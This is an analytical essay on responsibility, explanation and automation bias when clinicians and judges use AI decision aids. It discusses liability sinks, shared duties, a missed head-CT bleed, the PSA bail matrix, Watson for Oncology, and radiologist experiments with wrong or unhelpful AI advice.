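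Bagave and colleagues take their idea of accountability from Mark Bovens, who calls the party that must explain itself the actor and whoever may question and judge it the forum. The actor is hard to identify when many people contribute to a recommendation, which is known as the problem of "many hands". They also mention a problem of "many eyes", which arises when several forums could question the actor.

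Better records would often help show who is responsible. But a death can result from several small, excusable contributions, and then nobody would deserve much blame, even if the records were perfect.

In practice, people tend to hold whoever signed off on the decision responsible. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 27 dealt with accountability, and 13 of those left responsibility with the clinician. Two pointed out that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision as well. Strong and colleagues call this a mismatch between responsibility and control, and found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it.

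Madeleine Elish calls the human side of the mismatch the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) make a similar point about legal liability. They call the clinician a "liability sink" because she draws liability away from people whose earlier decisions she couldn't influence, as a heat sink draws heat away from an engineering component. Their white paper, funded by the Medical Protection Society's foundation, proposes that systems not make recommendations until lawmakers revise product liability. Whether patients and jurors do blame the nearest human is a separate, empirical question.

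Smith and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that a clinician is in charge so that somebody will weigh the advice and catch mistakes. The second is that her employer usually pays any damages, so it may not matter much that the law holds her liable. They answer that she can't catch mistakes in reasoning she can't inspect, that a lawsuit harms a doctor in ways that money doesn't cover, and that a developer who faces no liability has little reason to make its product safer than profit requires. The first answer depends on the system. A clinician who had a clear image and plenty of time, but didn't look, is not a crumple zone taking the blame for a mistake she couldn't have caught.

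### Duties before the harm and blame after it

Smith and colleagues distinguish prospective responsibility, a duty owed in advance, from retrospective responsibility, which is accountability for harm caused by failing in that duty. Clinicians carry both. Professional codes set out their duties, and clinicians who breach them can be removed from the register after a fitness-to-practise hearing. Developers have no comparable code or register. If a vendor insists that its product only informs the doctor's decision, the doctor is left with all the responsibility.

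The argument that this is unjust starts from the premise that a developer who designs a system to influence clinical decisions has chosen to affect patients, and therefore owes them a duty of care. The developer must consider how the system could harm patients and reduce the risk. It can foresee that the system will sometimes be wrong and that a clinician will sometimes accept the wrong answer. If it releases the system anyway, it shares responsibility when both happen. A "user beware" warning fulfills only part of the duty, because the developer knows that clinicians will not catch every error.

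Their example is a real model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, though no hospital deployed it. Asthmatic patients in its data died less often than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care, so the model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Suppose a hospital had used it to decide whom to send home. A doctor should know not to discharge an asthmatic with pneumonia, but the developer should foresee that someone might do it when the hospital is crowded in winter.

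The argument is weaker for head CTs because it relies on the clinician being unable to detect the error. That may be true of a program like IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by processing more evidence than a doctor could read. But a radiologist can open the same slices as the software and judge the bright line for herself. Smith and colleagues accept that their argument has "less bite" where a clinician can understand the system, though they doubt that clinicians will ever be able to understand complex systems. Part of the argument still applies to head CTs, since a warning to review every image doesn't give the radiologist time to do so. But the hospital controls how much time she has, and Smith and colleagues say little about hospitals.

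### Judgments that somebody can defend

In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, a short position paper for a workshop, Ye (2026) proposes that institutions start from the problem of "unowned judgment", a conclusion that AI has shaped and that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind. Ye thinks institutions overlook this problem because they usually ask whether someone used AI, whether they disclosed it and whether anyone could detect it. In academic peer review, a reviewer who uses a language model to polish her own criticisms still owns them, but one who submits a model's objections without being able to assess them does not. Ye wants institutions to identify the judgments that a person must be able to understand, endorse and defend, and must take responsibility for correcting.

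The same test applies in clinics and courts. A radiologist owns the judgment that a scan shows no blood if she can explain why the bright line on it looks like membrane. A judge can own the finding that a defendant missed a hearing last year, but she would struggle to defend the three points that the PSA adds for a pending charge. The researchers who built the formula own the decision to add those points, and a defendant who wants an explanation needs a way to reach them.

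Ownership can be sincere but misplaced, because a doctor who has absorbed the system's answer may explain and endorse it as her own, much like the radiologist who counts a flag twice. If she lacks the time to form her own view, requiring her to own the judgment just confirms her as the liability sink. Ye leaves room for an institution to own a judgment, which would be fairer in her case.

### Three ways to share responsibility

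Smith and colleagues want clinicians and developers to share responsibility. Bagave and colleagues likewise propose "joint accountability" between clinicians and the AI team, though they haven't tested the idea or specified how much each party should bear. Sharing can mean several things, and the differences matter to the person harmed.

Shared responsibility can mean dividing the blame into shares. Smith and colleagues propose that an inquiry set each party's share after the event, ideally by criteria the parties agreed before deployment, and they suggest pooled insurance to cover the cost. Shares work well for money, which has a fixed total, but badly for explanations, since a developer with 30 per cent of the blame for a death doesn't owe the family 30 per cent of an explanation. Dividing blame this way also gives every party a reason to exaggerate the others' shares.

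Joint and several liability separates compensating an injured person from dividing the damages among the liable parties. The injured person can claim the whole sum from any one of those parties, who must then recover contributions from the rest. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that the doctor may still bear a larger share than her part in the decision warrants.

Sharing responsibility can also mean assigning each party its own duties before anyone is hurt. The developer tests the software and reports its weaknesses, the hospital provides time and staff, and the radiologist reads the images. Each is fully responsible for its own duty. Problems arise when nobody thought to assign a duty. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner and the software starts wrongly flagging more scans. The developer never sees the hospital's scans, and the hospital assumes the developer is monitoring the software, so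 neither monitors it.

An institution can also answer as a whole, whichever employee made the mistake. Smith and colleagues favour this for software companies, since hardly anyone could trace a harmful output to one programmer. It suits hospitals too, because a trainee who read a scan may have left by the time the patient's family asks about it. But when an institution answers for everyone, its employees can avoid explaining what they did, and the family may receive only a letter of regret.

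None of this gives the family one party who must answer unless somebody names that party in advance, and joint accountability alone doesn't name one. Bovens's definition requires an actor whom the forum can question, so this is a serious omission. Kiener's idea of answerability suggests a remedy, because a duty to explain, unlike a debt, doesn't shrink when several people share it. The hospital could owe the family a complete answer and demand answers in turn from the radiologist and the developer.

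### The missed bleed under four accounts

In the head-CT example, the software flagged a thin bright line along the falx, the radiologist took it for membrane, and the man went home and died.

One view is that the clinician alone is responsible. The flag was right, but that doesn't prove she was careless to dismiss it. A radiologist who knew that her system often raised false flags along the falx, and who studied the line, might reasonably have dismissed it. Whether she is at fault depends mostly on whether a competent colleague would have seen blood in the same images. If a colleague would have missed it too, she owes the family an explanation, and on this view they can't ask anyone else for one.

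The case against the developer seems weak, since its software found the bleed. It becomes stronger if the company knew that false alarms along the falx were leading radiologists to ignore flags there, and did nothing. It would be stronger still if the software had raised no flag. Tests can reveal that a program misses thin bleeds along the falx, so a developer that kept such results from its customers couldn't claim that the error was unforeseeable.

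The case against the hospital depends on facts that the scan doesn't show, including how many scans the radiologist had to read that night, whether she could call a senior colleague, and whether patients went home before a senior had checked the report. If managers had raised her caseload because they expected the software to save time, she had the authority to accept or reject its flag but too little time to examine it. Most of the responsibility would then lie with whoever planned the shift. If the department was quiet and she could reach a senior colleague, most of it would be hers.

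An account of shared duties looks for breaches by each party:

| Party | Duty | Fact that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test for thin bleeds along the falx and give buyers the results | The company knew of the weak spot and left it out of the instructions |
| Hospital | Provide time, a senior to call, and local figures on how often flags are right | Nobody had counted the false flags since installation |
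| Radiologist | Read every slice and record why she dismissed the flag | She closed the alert without opening the slices |
| Emergency doctor | Weigh the report against the patient's condition before discharge | The man was still confused when he left |

Several of these facts could be true at once, and no party's breach excuses another's. It is also possible that everyone did their duty and the man died anyway. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. That may settle who pays, but the family would still want to know what happened. The hospital is the natural party to tell them, because it chose the software, employs the radiologist and keeps the records.

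### When the decision-maker is a judge

An American judge is immune from damages suits, so she can't literally be a liability sink. Someone attacked by a released defendant generally has no claim against her, and neither does someone jailed for months after a mistaken "No Release Recommended". She can still be a moral crumple zone if newspapers and voters blame her for a release that the matrix recommended.

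Appeals, the formal check on her decisions, catch some mistakes better than others. A detained defendant can challenge the ruling, and a higher court can review whether the reasons support it, but the court can't find out whether the prediction was right. A mistaken detention leaves no evidence like the visible new arrest that may follow a mistaken release. Retrospective responsibility depends on somebody noticing the harm, so for people in detention, much more depends on duties that others carry out beforehand, such as testing the formula, justifying the matrix and checking the nine answers.

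The PSA leaves little room for the kind of responsibility gap Matthias describes, but many people contribute to each decision. Researchers chose the weights, New Jersey's courts wrote the rule that turned a score into a recommendation to detain, court staff looked up the record, and the judge signed the order. An appeals court reviews the judge's order, and a hearing on one defendant's bail is poorly suited to disputing how many points a pending charge should carry.

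A judge who cites an instrument's recommendation to detain gives a reason for detention only if she can explain why the score should count against this defendant. Ye's test fits courts better than hospitals, because a judge who must give reasons already has to defend her ruling. But she can also decide on the basis of the recommendation and write her reasons afterward, and an appeal court reading them may be unable to tell.

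## Arguments over explanation and human autonomy

An appeals court reads a judge's reasons to see whether they support her order. An engineer investigating why a neural network missed a bleed wants to know what happened inside the network. Both want an explanation, but an answer that satisfies one may be useless to the other.

### What an explanation is for

A professional wants an explanation so that she can check the advice before acting on it. She can do this without an accurate account of how the software works. If a coloured patch on a brain scan leads her to a bright line along the falx, she can judge the line for herself, even if the network was responding to something else nearby.

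A person who wants to contest a result needs to know what would have changed it. Suppose the missed hearing on the 22-year-old defendant's record belongs to another man with the same name. The defendant's lawyer can find the mistake in the PSA report, and correcting it removes two of his four points for risk of missing court and one of his seven for risk of a new arrest. She would not have learned this if she had been told only that his court history mattered most.

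An investigator needs a faithful explanation, because a plausible but false one leads engineers to repair the wrong thing. She also needs to know which version of the software ran and what data it received. Bagave and colleagues therefore treat explainability as only one tool for accountability.

Giving reasons is also a form of respect. A court that jails a man owes him its reasons because he can understand and judge them, even if nothing he could say would change the outcome. Such reasons have to come from someone who takes responsibility for them.

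Designers offer several kinds of explanation. A feature-importance map marks the parts of an image, or the items in a record, that most affected the output. An interpretable model, like the PSA, uses a calculation that a person can follow in full. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports how Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues distinguish interpretable models from "explainable" AI, in which a simpler function imitates the outputs of a black box (a system whose workings people can't inspect) that still makes the decisions. If the simpler function matches the black box in 95 cases out of 100, then in the other five it explains an answer that the black box didn't give. Even in the 95, the black box may have reached its answer differently.

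*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system, improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and software, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The last claim is weaker when clinicians can't confirm what the explanation highlights. If a heat map directs a doctor to part of a scan and she sees blood there, the blood justifies her diagnosis, regardless of what led her to look. If she sees none, she can still cite the map, but it gives her little reason to believe the diagnosis.

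A language model can write a rationale for its answer in ordinary sentences, but it generates both by producing likely text, so the rationale may not describe the calculation behind the answer. A hospital can test this by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the candidate diagnoses in a question. If the answer changes and the rationale doesn't mention the order, the rationale has left out something that affected the answer.

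| | Checking the advice | Contesting the result | Finding the fault | Giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-importance map | Shows where to look | Rarely shows what would change the result | A clue that engineers must test | A location is not a reason |
| Interpretable model | Anyone can follow each step | Shows which entry to correct and what difference it makes | Shows which rule went wrong | States the rule, which somebody must still defend |
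| Language model's rationale | Makes claims to test against the case | Offers arguments to answer, perhaps not the ones that counted | Unreliable as a record | Only if a person adopts the reasons and can defend them |

### Accuracy against explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is still sure how lithium steadies mood. Defenders of opaque AI systems conclude that careful testing can justify relying on something nobody can explain.

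Medicine's explanations have also done harm. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) recounts how doctors once blamed sudden infant deaths on an enlarged thymus, a gland in the chest that they thought was blocking the airway. Their idea of a normal thymus came from the bodies of poor infants, whose glands had shrunk through disease and malnutrition. Doctors irradiated the glands of thousands of patients, which greatly raised their risk of thyroid and breast cancer. The paper uses the story to warn against adopting technology in haste, but the story also shows the danger of trusting a neat, untested explanation.

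If interpretable systems are less accurate, choosing one because people can follow its reasoning may lead to more deaths. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to the charge that preferring such systems is a "lethal prejudice". An earlier draft of the paper argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this gives designers a reason to build interpretable ones. The Stockholm head-CT figures show how a less accurate system could do more good. The best system flagged 17 bleeds that first readers had missed. If radiologists had acted on half of those flags, they would have caught eight or nine bleeds. With an interpretable system that flagged only 13, they would have caught nine or ten if they had acted on three-quarters of its flags. Only trials can show whether explanations have that effect,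 and whether they also make people accept more false flags.

The comparison with aspirin has limits too. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, whereas the Stockholm test measured how often the flags were right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, add that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. They imagine a program that has learned to associate living near a toxic factory with severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later, the program may then overdiagnose severe cancer there, even if nobody has altered it, and patients may have surgery they don't need.

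Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque systems with computational reliabilism, the theory that a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Suppose a program calculates chemotherapy doses. Its developers can compare its answers with known solutions and experimental data, and check that the results don't depend on some quirk of the model. Experts can assess it, and its methods have a record of success or failure. If this evidence is good, the doctor can trust a dose she couldn't have worked out herself.

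Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation software only moves the problem of opacity to another algorithm. A user who can't see inside the original system can't see inside the one that produces a heat map either. But they don't think that trusting a result is enough to decide what to do. When a program reliably predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

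Véliz and colleagues reply that facts and values are harder to separate than Durán and Jongsma suggest. A program that recommends a course of chemotherapy may contain value judgments about pain or longevity that neither doctor nor patient can find. Véliz and colleagues also point out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent, saying in one place that their theory doesn't require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary for establishing reliability.

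The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further. According to Durán and Jongsma, she holds that black boxes have no place in sensitive fields such as medicine and that designers should build interpretable models instead. Durán and Jongsma's objection to heat maps doesn't apply to this proposal, because an interpretable model needs no further algorithm to explain it. The PSA, for example, calculates its score with a sum that people can read. They also object that interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI, but that depends on how much accuracy those models give up. A short formula may lose little when the data consist of nine recorded facts, but it is hard to imagine one that could interpret the pixels of a CT scan.

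The choice also depends on whether a person can check the output by other means. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Why accuracy is not enough in court

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (Salloch and Eriksen, 2024) cites a study by van der Veer and colleagues in which participants valued explainability less in healthcare than elsewhere, especially when they weighed it against accuracy. That makes sense, because patients are harmed by a medical system's mistakes but also benefit from its accuracy. But when a court detains someone based on a prediction, the public may gain some safety, while the person detained loses their liberty. The formula's accuracy explains why the public might want to use it, but not why the person detained should accept it.

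A court's order is legitimate partly because the court gives reasons for it. Reasons let the defendant show that a fact the court relied on is false or irrelevant, and they commit the court to treating similar cases alike. A prediction may do neither, even if it is accurate. If people who often change their phone number miss court more often, a formula could use that, but it would be a poor reason to jail anyone. And if a defendant stays in jail, nobody can check whether he would have missed court.

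A risk score is harder to challenge when its formula is secret. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed a sentencing judge to consider a risk score even though the vendor kept its weights secret. A defendant in that position may correct a wrong entry without learning whether it mattered, and he can't argue that the formula gives it too much weight, even if the formula is simple. If the score came from a neural network, publishing the weights wouldn't help much, because his lawyer could learn almost nothing from a list of millions of them.

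Durán and Jongsma cite an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that machines shouldn't have to meet a higher standard of transparency than people do. A judge's written reasons may leave out what influenced her decision, but she is publicly committed to them, and a higher court can overturn her order if those reasons don't support it. A formula's output gives the higher court nothing comparable to review unless somebody defends the formula.

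### The professional's own judgment

Doctors may value their independence for its own sake, but patients have an interest in it too, because a doctor who merely repeats the software's answer adds nothing to it. Janhonen and colleagues say decision support becomes "decision substitution" when no clinician could assess all the factors behind a recommendation in the time available.

That test seems too strict. A radiologist couldn't assess every weight in a head-CT network, but she can read the scan and reach a different conclusion. Janhonen and colleagues give an example that points to a better test. A program recommends sending a patient home with physiotherapy, even though he can't walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs. A clinician who knows about the stairs can reject the recommendation without understanding the program, but she needs time to ask where he lives and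 the authority to keep him in hospital.

A radiologist also needs skill to check the software's work. If radiologists stop studying unflagged scans closely, they may lose the ability to find what the software misses. Studies of hospitals are needed to show how often this happens. The moral objection is that patients would still be relying on a human check that no longer worked, even though nobody had decided to remove it. Trainees who never acquire the skill have done nothing wrong, so the duty to preserve it falls mainly on the hospitals that train them.

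Losing a skill is serious when a doctor's job is to catch the software's mistakes or to take over when it fails. A doctor who can no longer do a calculation by hand has lost little if the software does it reliably.

### Whose values rank the treatments?

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, quote a description of how it worked. The software extracted details such as the cancer's stage from the patient's record, and the doctor checked them and added anything relevant. It then listed treatments as green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without signs of the cancer. The doctor could also look up their side effects.

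McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, warns that fixed and hidden value judgments in AI decision-support systems could make medicine more paternalistic again. Ranking treatments by disease-free survival assumes that this is what the patient cares about most. It can also make the choice look like a technical problem with a right answer, so that neither doctor nor patient asks what the patient wants.

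In an invented example, treatment A keeps 70 in 100 patients free of disease for five years but leaves 40 with permanent numbness in their hands. Treatment B keeps 64 free of disease and leaves 10 with numbness. A ranking by disease-free survival puts A first. But B leaves 30 fewer patients with numbness and only six fewer free of disease, so it is better for anyone who minds numbness more than a fifth as much as the return of the cancer, as a pianist might well do.

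Di Nucci (2019), in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that machine learning could take account of a patient's values better than an overworked oncologist can. He also says that Watson only advised, while the doctor and patient decided. He adds that if it is wrong to give patients a ranked list of treatments before asking what they want, it was also wrong when doctors did it.

He is right about the doctors, but his distinction between advice and decisions is less convincing. A patient who sees one treatment in green and another in amber has already received a strong hint about which to choose. Di Nucci and colleagues acknowledge that Watson supported decisions partly by proposing answers, so its influence could range from very little to full control.

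Di Nucci ends by worrying that building patients' values into the calculation might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. But a ranking by disease-free survival is not purely medical either, since it already puts survival ahead of comfort. A program could instead estimate each outcome separately and let the patient decide how much each one matters, which would be one way to build what McDougall calls "value-flexible" AI.

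The case also shows a gap in the accuracy argument. Whether a scan shows blood is a question of fact, but nobody can call a ranking of treatments accurate without first deciding what the patient should want. Instead of accuracy, researchers measured how often Watson agreed with oncologists. Di Nucci and colleagues report agreement in 96 per cent of lung cancer cases and 81 per cent of colon cancer cases in an Indian study, and in 83 per cent of all cases in a Thai one. Both studies counted a case as agreement if the oncologists' choice appeared under green or amber. Some of the disagreement in Thailand arose because local doctors preferred guidelines from outside the United States, a difference in medical practice that isn't necessarily anyone's error.

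Durán and Jongsma argue that the threat to the patient's autonomy here comes from offering too little choice, not from opacity, since a fully transparent program could also offer too little. McDougall could object to Watson's ranking because she knew its criterion, which supports their argument to some extent. Patients are worse off when nobody can tell what the criterion is.

Good advice can also increase a patient's autonomy, since nobody can choose a treatment they have never heard of. The ASCO Post's *Physician-Complementing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* observes that guidelines assume patients care most about survival or delaying the cancer's progress, and suggests using AI to help patients and oncologists set their own priorities. A program that asked the pianist about her hands before listing treatments could give her more say than a hurried consultation without software.

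### The case for a human judge

Some medical scores put patients in a position much like a defendant's. Salloch and Eriksen discuss software that predicts whether a patient will misuse opioids. A doctor may believe the score over the account of a patient in pain and refuse him painkillers.

A common argument for human judges is that a defendant deserves to be treated as an individual, whereas a score describes how people with similar records behaved. One reply is that judges generalise too, from the defendants they remember. Judges can't avoid generalising, but they can treat someone as an individual by being willing to hear why a generalisation doesn't fit. If the 22-year-old's sister has promised to drive him to court, a judge can question her and reconsider, but the PSA's nine factors don't include such a promise.

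A hearing also gives the defendant the chance to address the judge who has power over him and to hear her answer, which matters even if he loses. But at a hearing, his accent, his clothes and the judge's mood can affect the decision, while a formula gives two people with the same record the same score. A judge who routinely signs whatever the matrix recommends gives him neither a real hearing nor much protection from the formula's mistakes.

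Under this argument, a judge may still use a score, but it must not settle the matter before the defendant has spoken, so the judge needs to be able to depart from it for reasons the formula can't include. A published score may even help the defendant, because his lawyer can dispute a wrong entry more easily than a judge's hunch.

### What is the human in the loop there to do?

Laws and guidelines often call for a "human in the loop", but Salloch and Eriksen say nobody has made that person's role clear. They draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people reason together as "fellow workers", each open to challenge by the others. They want patients to help interpret the software's output as well as state their preferences. A patient who asks why the doctor agrees with the program makes her explain her reasons, and a doctor who expects the question has more reason to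 think before agreeing.

Salloch and Eriksen hope that patients' questions will reduce automation bias, since warning doctors about it has had little success. Their evidence is research showing that people reason more carefully when they expect to have to justify themselves, not a trial with patients. They deny that the proposal shifts responsibility onto patients, because asking questions doesn't make a patient accountable for the outcome. But a patient confused by a head injury can't question anyone, and even an alert patient can't ask about software without being told that the doctor used it.

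They also think a patient may need only a simple explanation if it establishes trust. For example, the doctor could say that the program looks for patterns and that experts labelled the data it learned from. But trust is a doubtful test, because a false explanation can establish it too. A patient who wants to question the advice would learn more from hearing how often the program is wrong about similar patients and what the doctor would have done without it.

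At a bail hearing, the defence lawyer's job is to ask such questions, but a patient in an emergency department at night has nobody in that role unless a relative has come along.

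## Experiments in which clinicians receive a flag, score or image reading

To measure how advice affects clinicians, researchers ask them to judge cases with and without it. They usually pick old cases whose answers are known from a laboratory result, later scans or a panel of experts. In a crossover trial, each clinician works under both conditions, with a gap of several weeks so that they forget the cases. Good software makes too few mistakes to study in a short experiment, so researchers who want to study bad advice often insert wrong answers at a known rate and let participants believe that the software produced them.

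### How an average gain can hide harm

Suppose a clinician gets 80 per cent of cases right on her own, and the software's advice is right in 90 per cent of cases. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) She scores 95 per cent when the advice is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong. Her average with the software is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895, or 89.5 per cent, so she gains 9.5 points. Over 1,000 cases the result looks like this:

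| | Cases | Correct alone | Correct with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 900 | 720 | 855 |
| Advice wrong | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 800 | 895 |

When the advice is wrong, the clinician gets 40 fewer cases right than she would have alone. Someone who reads only the average will see an overall improvement and won't learn about those 40 patients.

The same clinician both over-relies and under-relies on the software. She gives up correct answers when the advice is wrong, which is automation bias, but she also gets 45 cases wrong when the advice is right. Copying every answer from the software would have given her a score of 90 per cent, slightly more than she achieved by deciding case by case whether to follow it. If she had accepted all the right advice and ignored all the wrong advice, she would have scored 98 per cent. If the advice were right in fewer than about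 73 per cent of cases, she would do better without it.

The table assumes that the cases the software gets wrong are no harder for her than the rest. In practice they are often harder, which changes how much of the damage comes from the advice.

### Deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

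| Readers | Number | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the five most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). These figures compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, not assisted and unassisted readings, so they don't show how many of those mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the radiologists weren't using a real product.

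*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a small experiment in which nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms (bulges in the vessel wall), both with and without AI software. Some of the software's findings were false, such as a harmless widening where a small artery branches off. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually stubborn or trusting person could have shifted a result considerably, but the false marks clearly changed what the inexperienced readers reported.

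### Do explanations help clinicians catch mistakes?

Thomas Dratsch suggested to RSNA that designers could display the software's confidence level, hospitals could teach users how it produces its results, and users could be made to feel accountable for their own decisions. Other experiments have tried something close to each of these safeguards.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of AI advice in a randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from short case descriptions. Some clinicians received advice from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, with or without an image explanation. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI CONSILIUM* that the biased advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and that the visual explanations did not eliminate this effect.

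That result weakens the hope that explanations will help clinicians recognise bad advice. One possible reason is that a coloured patch over the lower lung is compatible with both pneumonia and fluid from heart failure, so it gives a clinician little reason to reject either diagnosis. Dratsch and colleagues' interface also offered a heat map, and readers still followed wrong suggestions, although the experiment didn't isolate the map's effect.

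Written explanations can make clinicians less critical of AI advice. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which generated explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. Newer explanations may be better, but a trial that supplies only correct advice can't show whether they help clinicians catch mistakes, because any explanation that made clinicians more likely to follow the advice would improve their results.

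### The missing gain among 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Sometimes they saw only the image, and sometimes they also received the patient's clinical history, the software's predictions, or both. The software, a 2019 academic model called CheXpert, gave a probability for each condition on every assisted scan. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

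CheXpert was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Its predictions did not improve their average performance, whereas the clinical history, which CheXpert was not given, reduced their average error by 4 per cent. The predictions did influence the radiologists, whose estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to them. Only 16 per cent said afterwards that they thought the software was inaccurate.

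The average stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions helped when the software gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when the probability was intermediate. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. For example, a radiologist who has correctly ruled out a condition may start to doubt her judgment when she sees that the software gives it a 45 per cent chance, even though that figure provides little information. Displaying the software's confidence, one of Dratsch's suggested safeguards, did not prevent this harm.

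Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how people combine evidence. It works with the logarithm of the odds, so that multiplying odds becomes addition:

log odds after advice = *b* × (evidence from the software) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner sets both *b* and *d* to 1, and counts the software's output as evidence only so far as it adds to her own reading. A radiologist whose *b* is smaller than her *d* gives the software too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation neglect". She may also treat the software's reading as independent of her own, although both are based on the same X-ray, a mistake they call "signal dependence neglect". The version of the model that best fitted their data included both mistakes.

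A radiologist can make both errors on a single scan. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shadow on the image leads her to put the odds of disease at 2 to 1. The software's prediction would multiply those odds by 3 if it were independent of her reading, but the software is mostly responding to the same shadow, so its prediction should multiply them by only 1.2. The correct result is 2.4 to 1, or a probability of 71 per cent. If she treats the prediction as independent, she arrives at 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. If she also gives it half the weight that independent evidence would deserve, measured on a logarithmic scale, she multiplies her odds by the square root of 3, about 1.7. That gives roughly 3.5 to 1, or 78 per cent, which is still too high even though she has underweighted the software.

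Agarwal and colleagues show that a radiologist who only underweights the software still benefits from it, because she moves in the right direction, though not far enough. Double counting, by contrast, can leave her worse off than if she had not seen the software's output. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, leaves out double counting and attributes the missing gain to automation neglect alone.

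It also removes much of the apparent conflict with the mammography experiment. Dratsch and colleagues counted mistakes that followed wrong suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to predictions in general, and they reserve "automation bias" for giving the software too much weight compared with one's own reading. The same radiologist can therefore show automation bias by the first measure and automation neglect by the second.

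Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists get better at combining the evidence, a hospital should assign most cases to a radiologist alone or to the software alone, and only rarely to a radiologist who can see the software's predictions. In his talk, Rajpurkar proposed letting the software read the cases it is confident about and giving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. That might reduce errors, but nobody would have read the scans the software handled, so nobody could defend those readings. The person who set the confidence threshold would therefore be accountable for much more.

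### Which radiologists benefit?

If some radiologists use AI advice well and others badly, a hospital might want to offer it only to those who benefit. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used data on 140 of the radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks to look for ways to identify them. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit, and radiologists who performed poorly without the software did not reliably gain more from it.

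That last finding contradicts the common belief that weaker readers gain most from AI, and Yu and colleagues show how a statistical mistake could produce that belief. A radiologist who has bad luck with a set of scans will probably do better on the same scans next time, with or without help. If researchers use those scans to measure both her starting skill and her improvement, the software will seem to have helped a weak reader. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the pattern largely disappeared. It came back when they deliberately used the same cases for both.

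The quality of the advice mattered more. Yu and colleagues measured errors on a scale from 0 to 100. When the software's probability was within 20 points of the experts' answer, the radiologists' error fell by an average of 0.7 points. When the software was more than 80 points off, their error rose by almost 17 points. Software errors that large barely affect an overall average because they were rare, with only 371 judgments in that group compared with 176,130 in the first.

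The mammogram and aneurysm studies found that experienced clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall benefit from advice that was mostly good. This difference may explain why their findings about experience seem to conflict. Experienced clinicians may reject more good suggestions as well as more bad ones, which would leave their overall benefit about the same as that of beginners.

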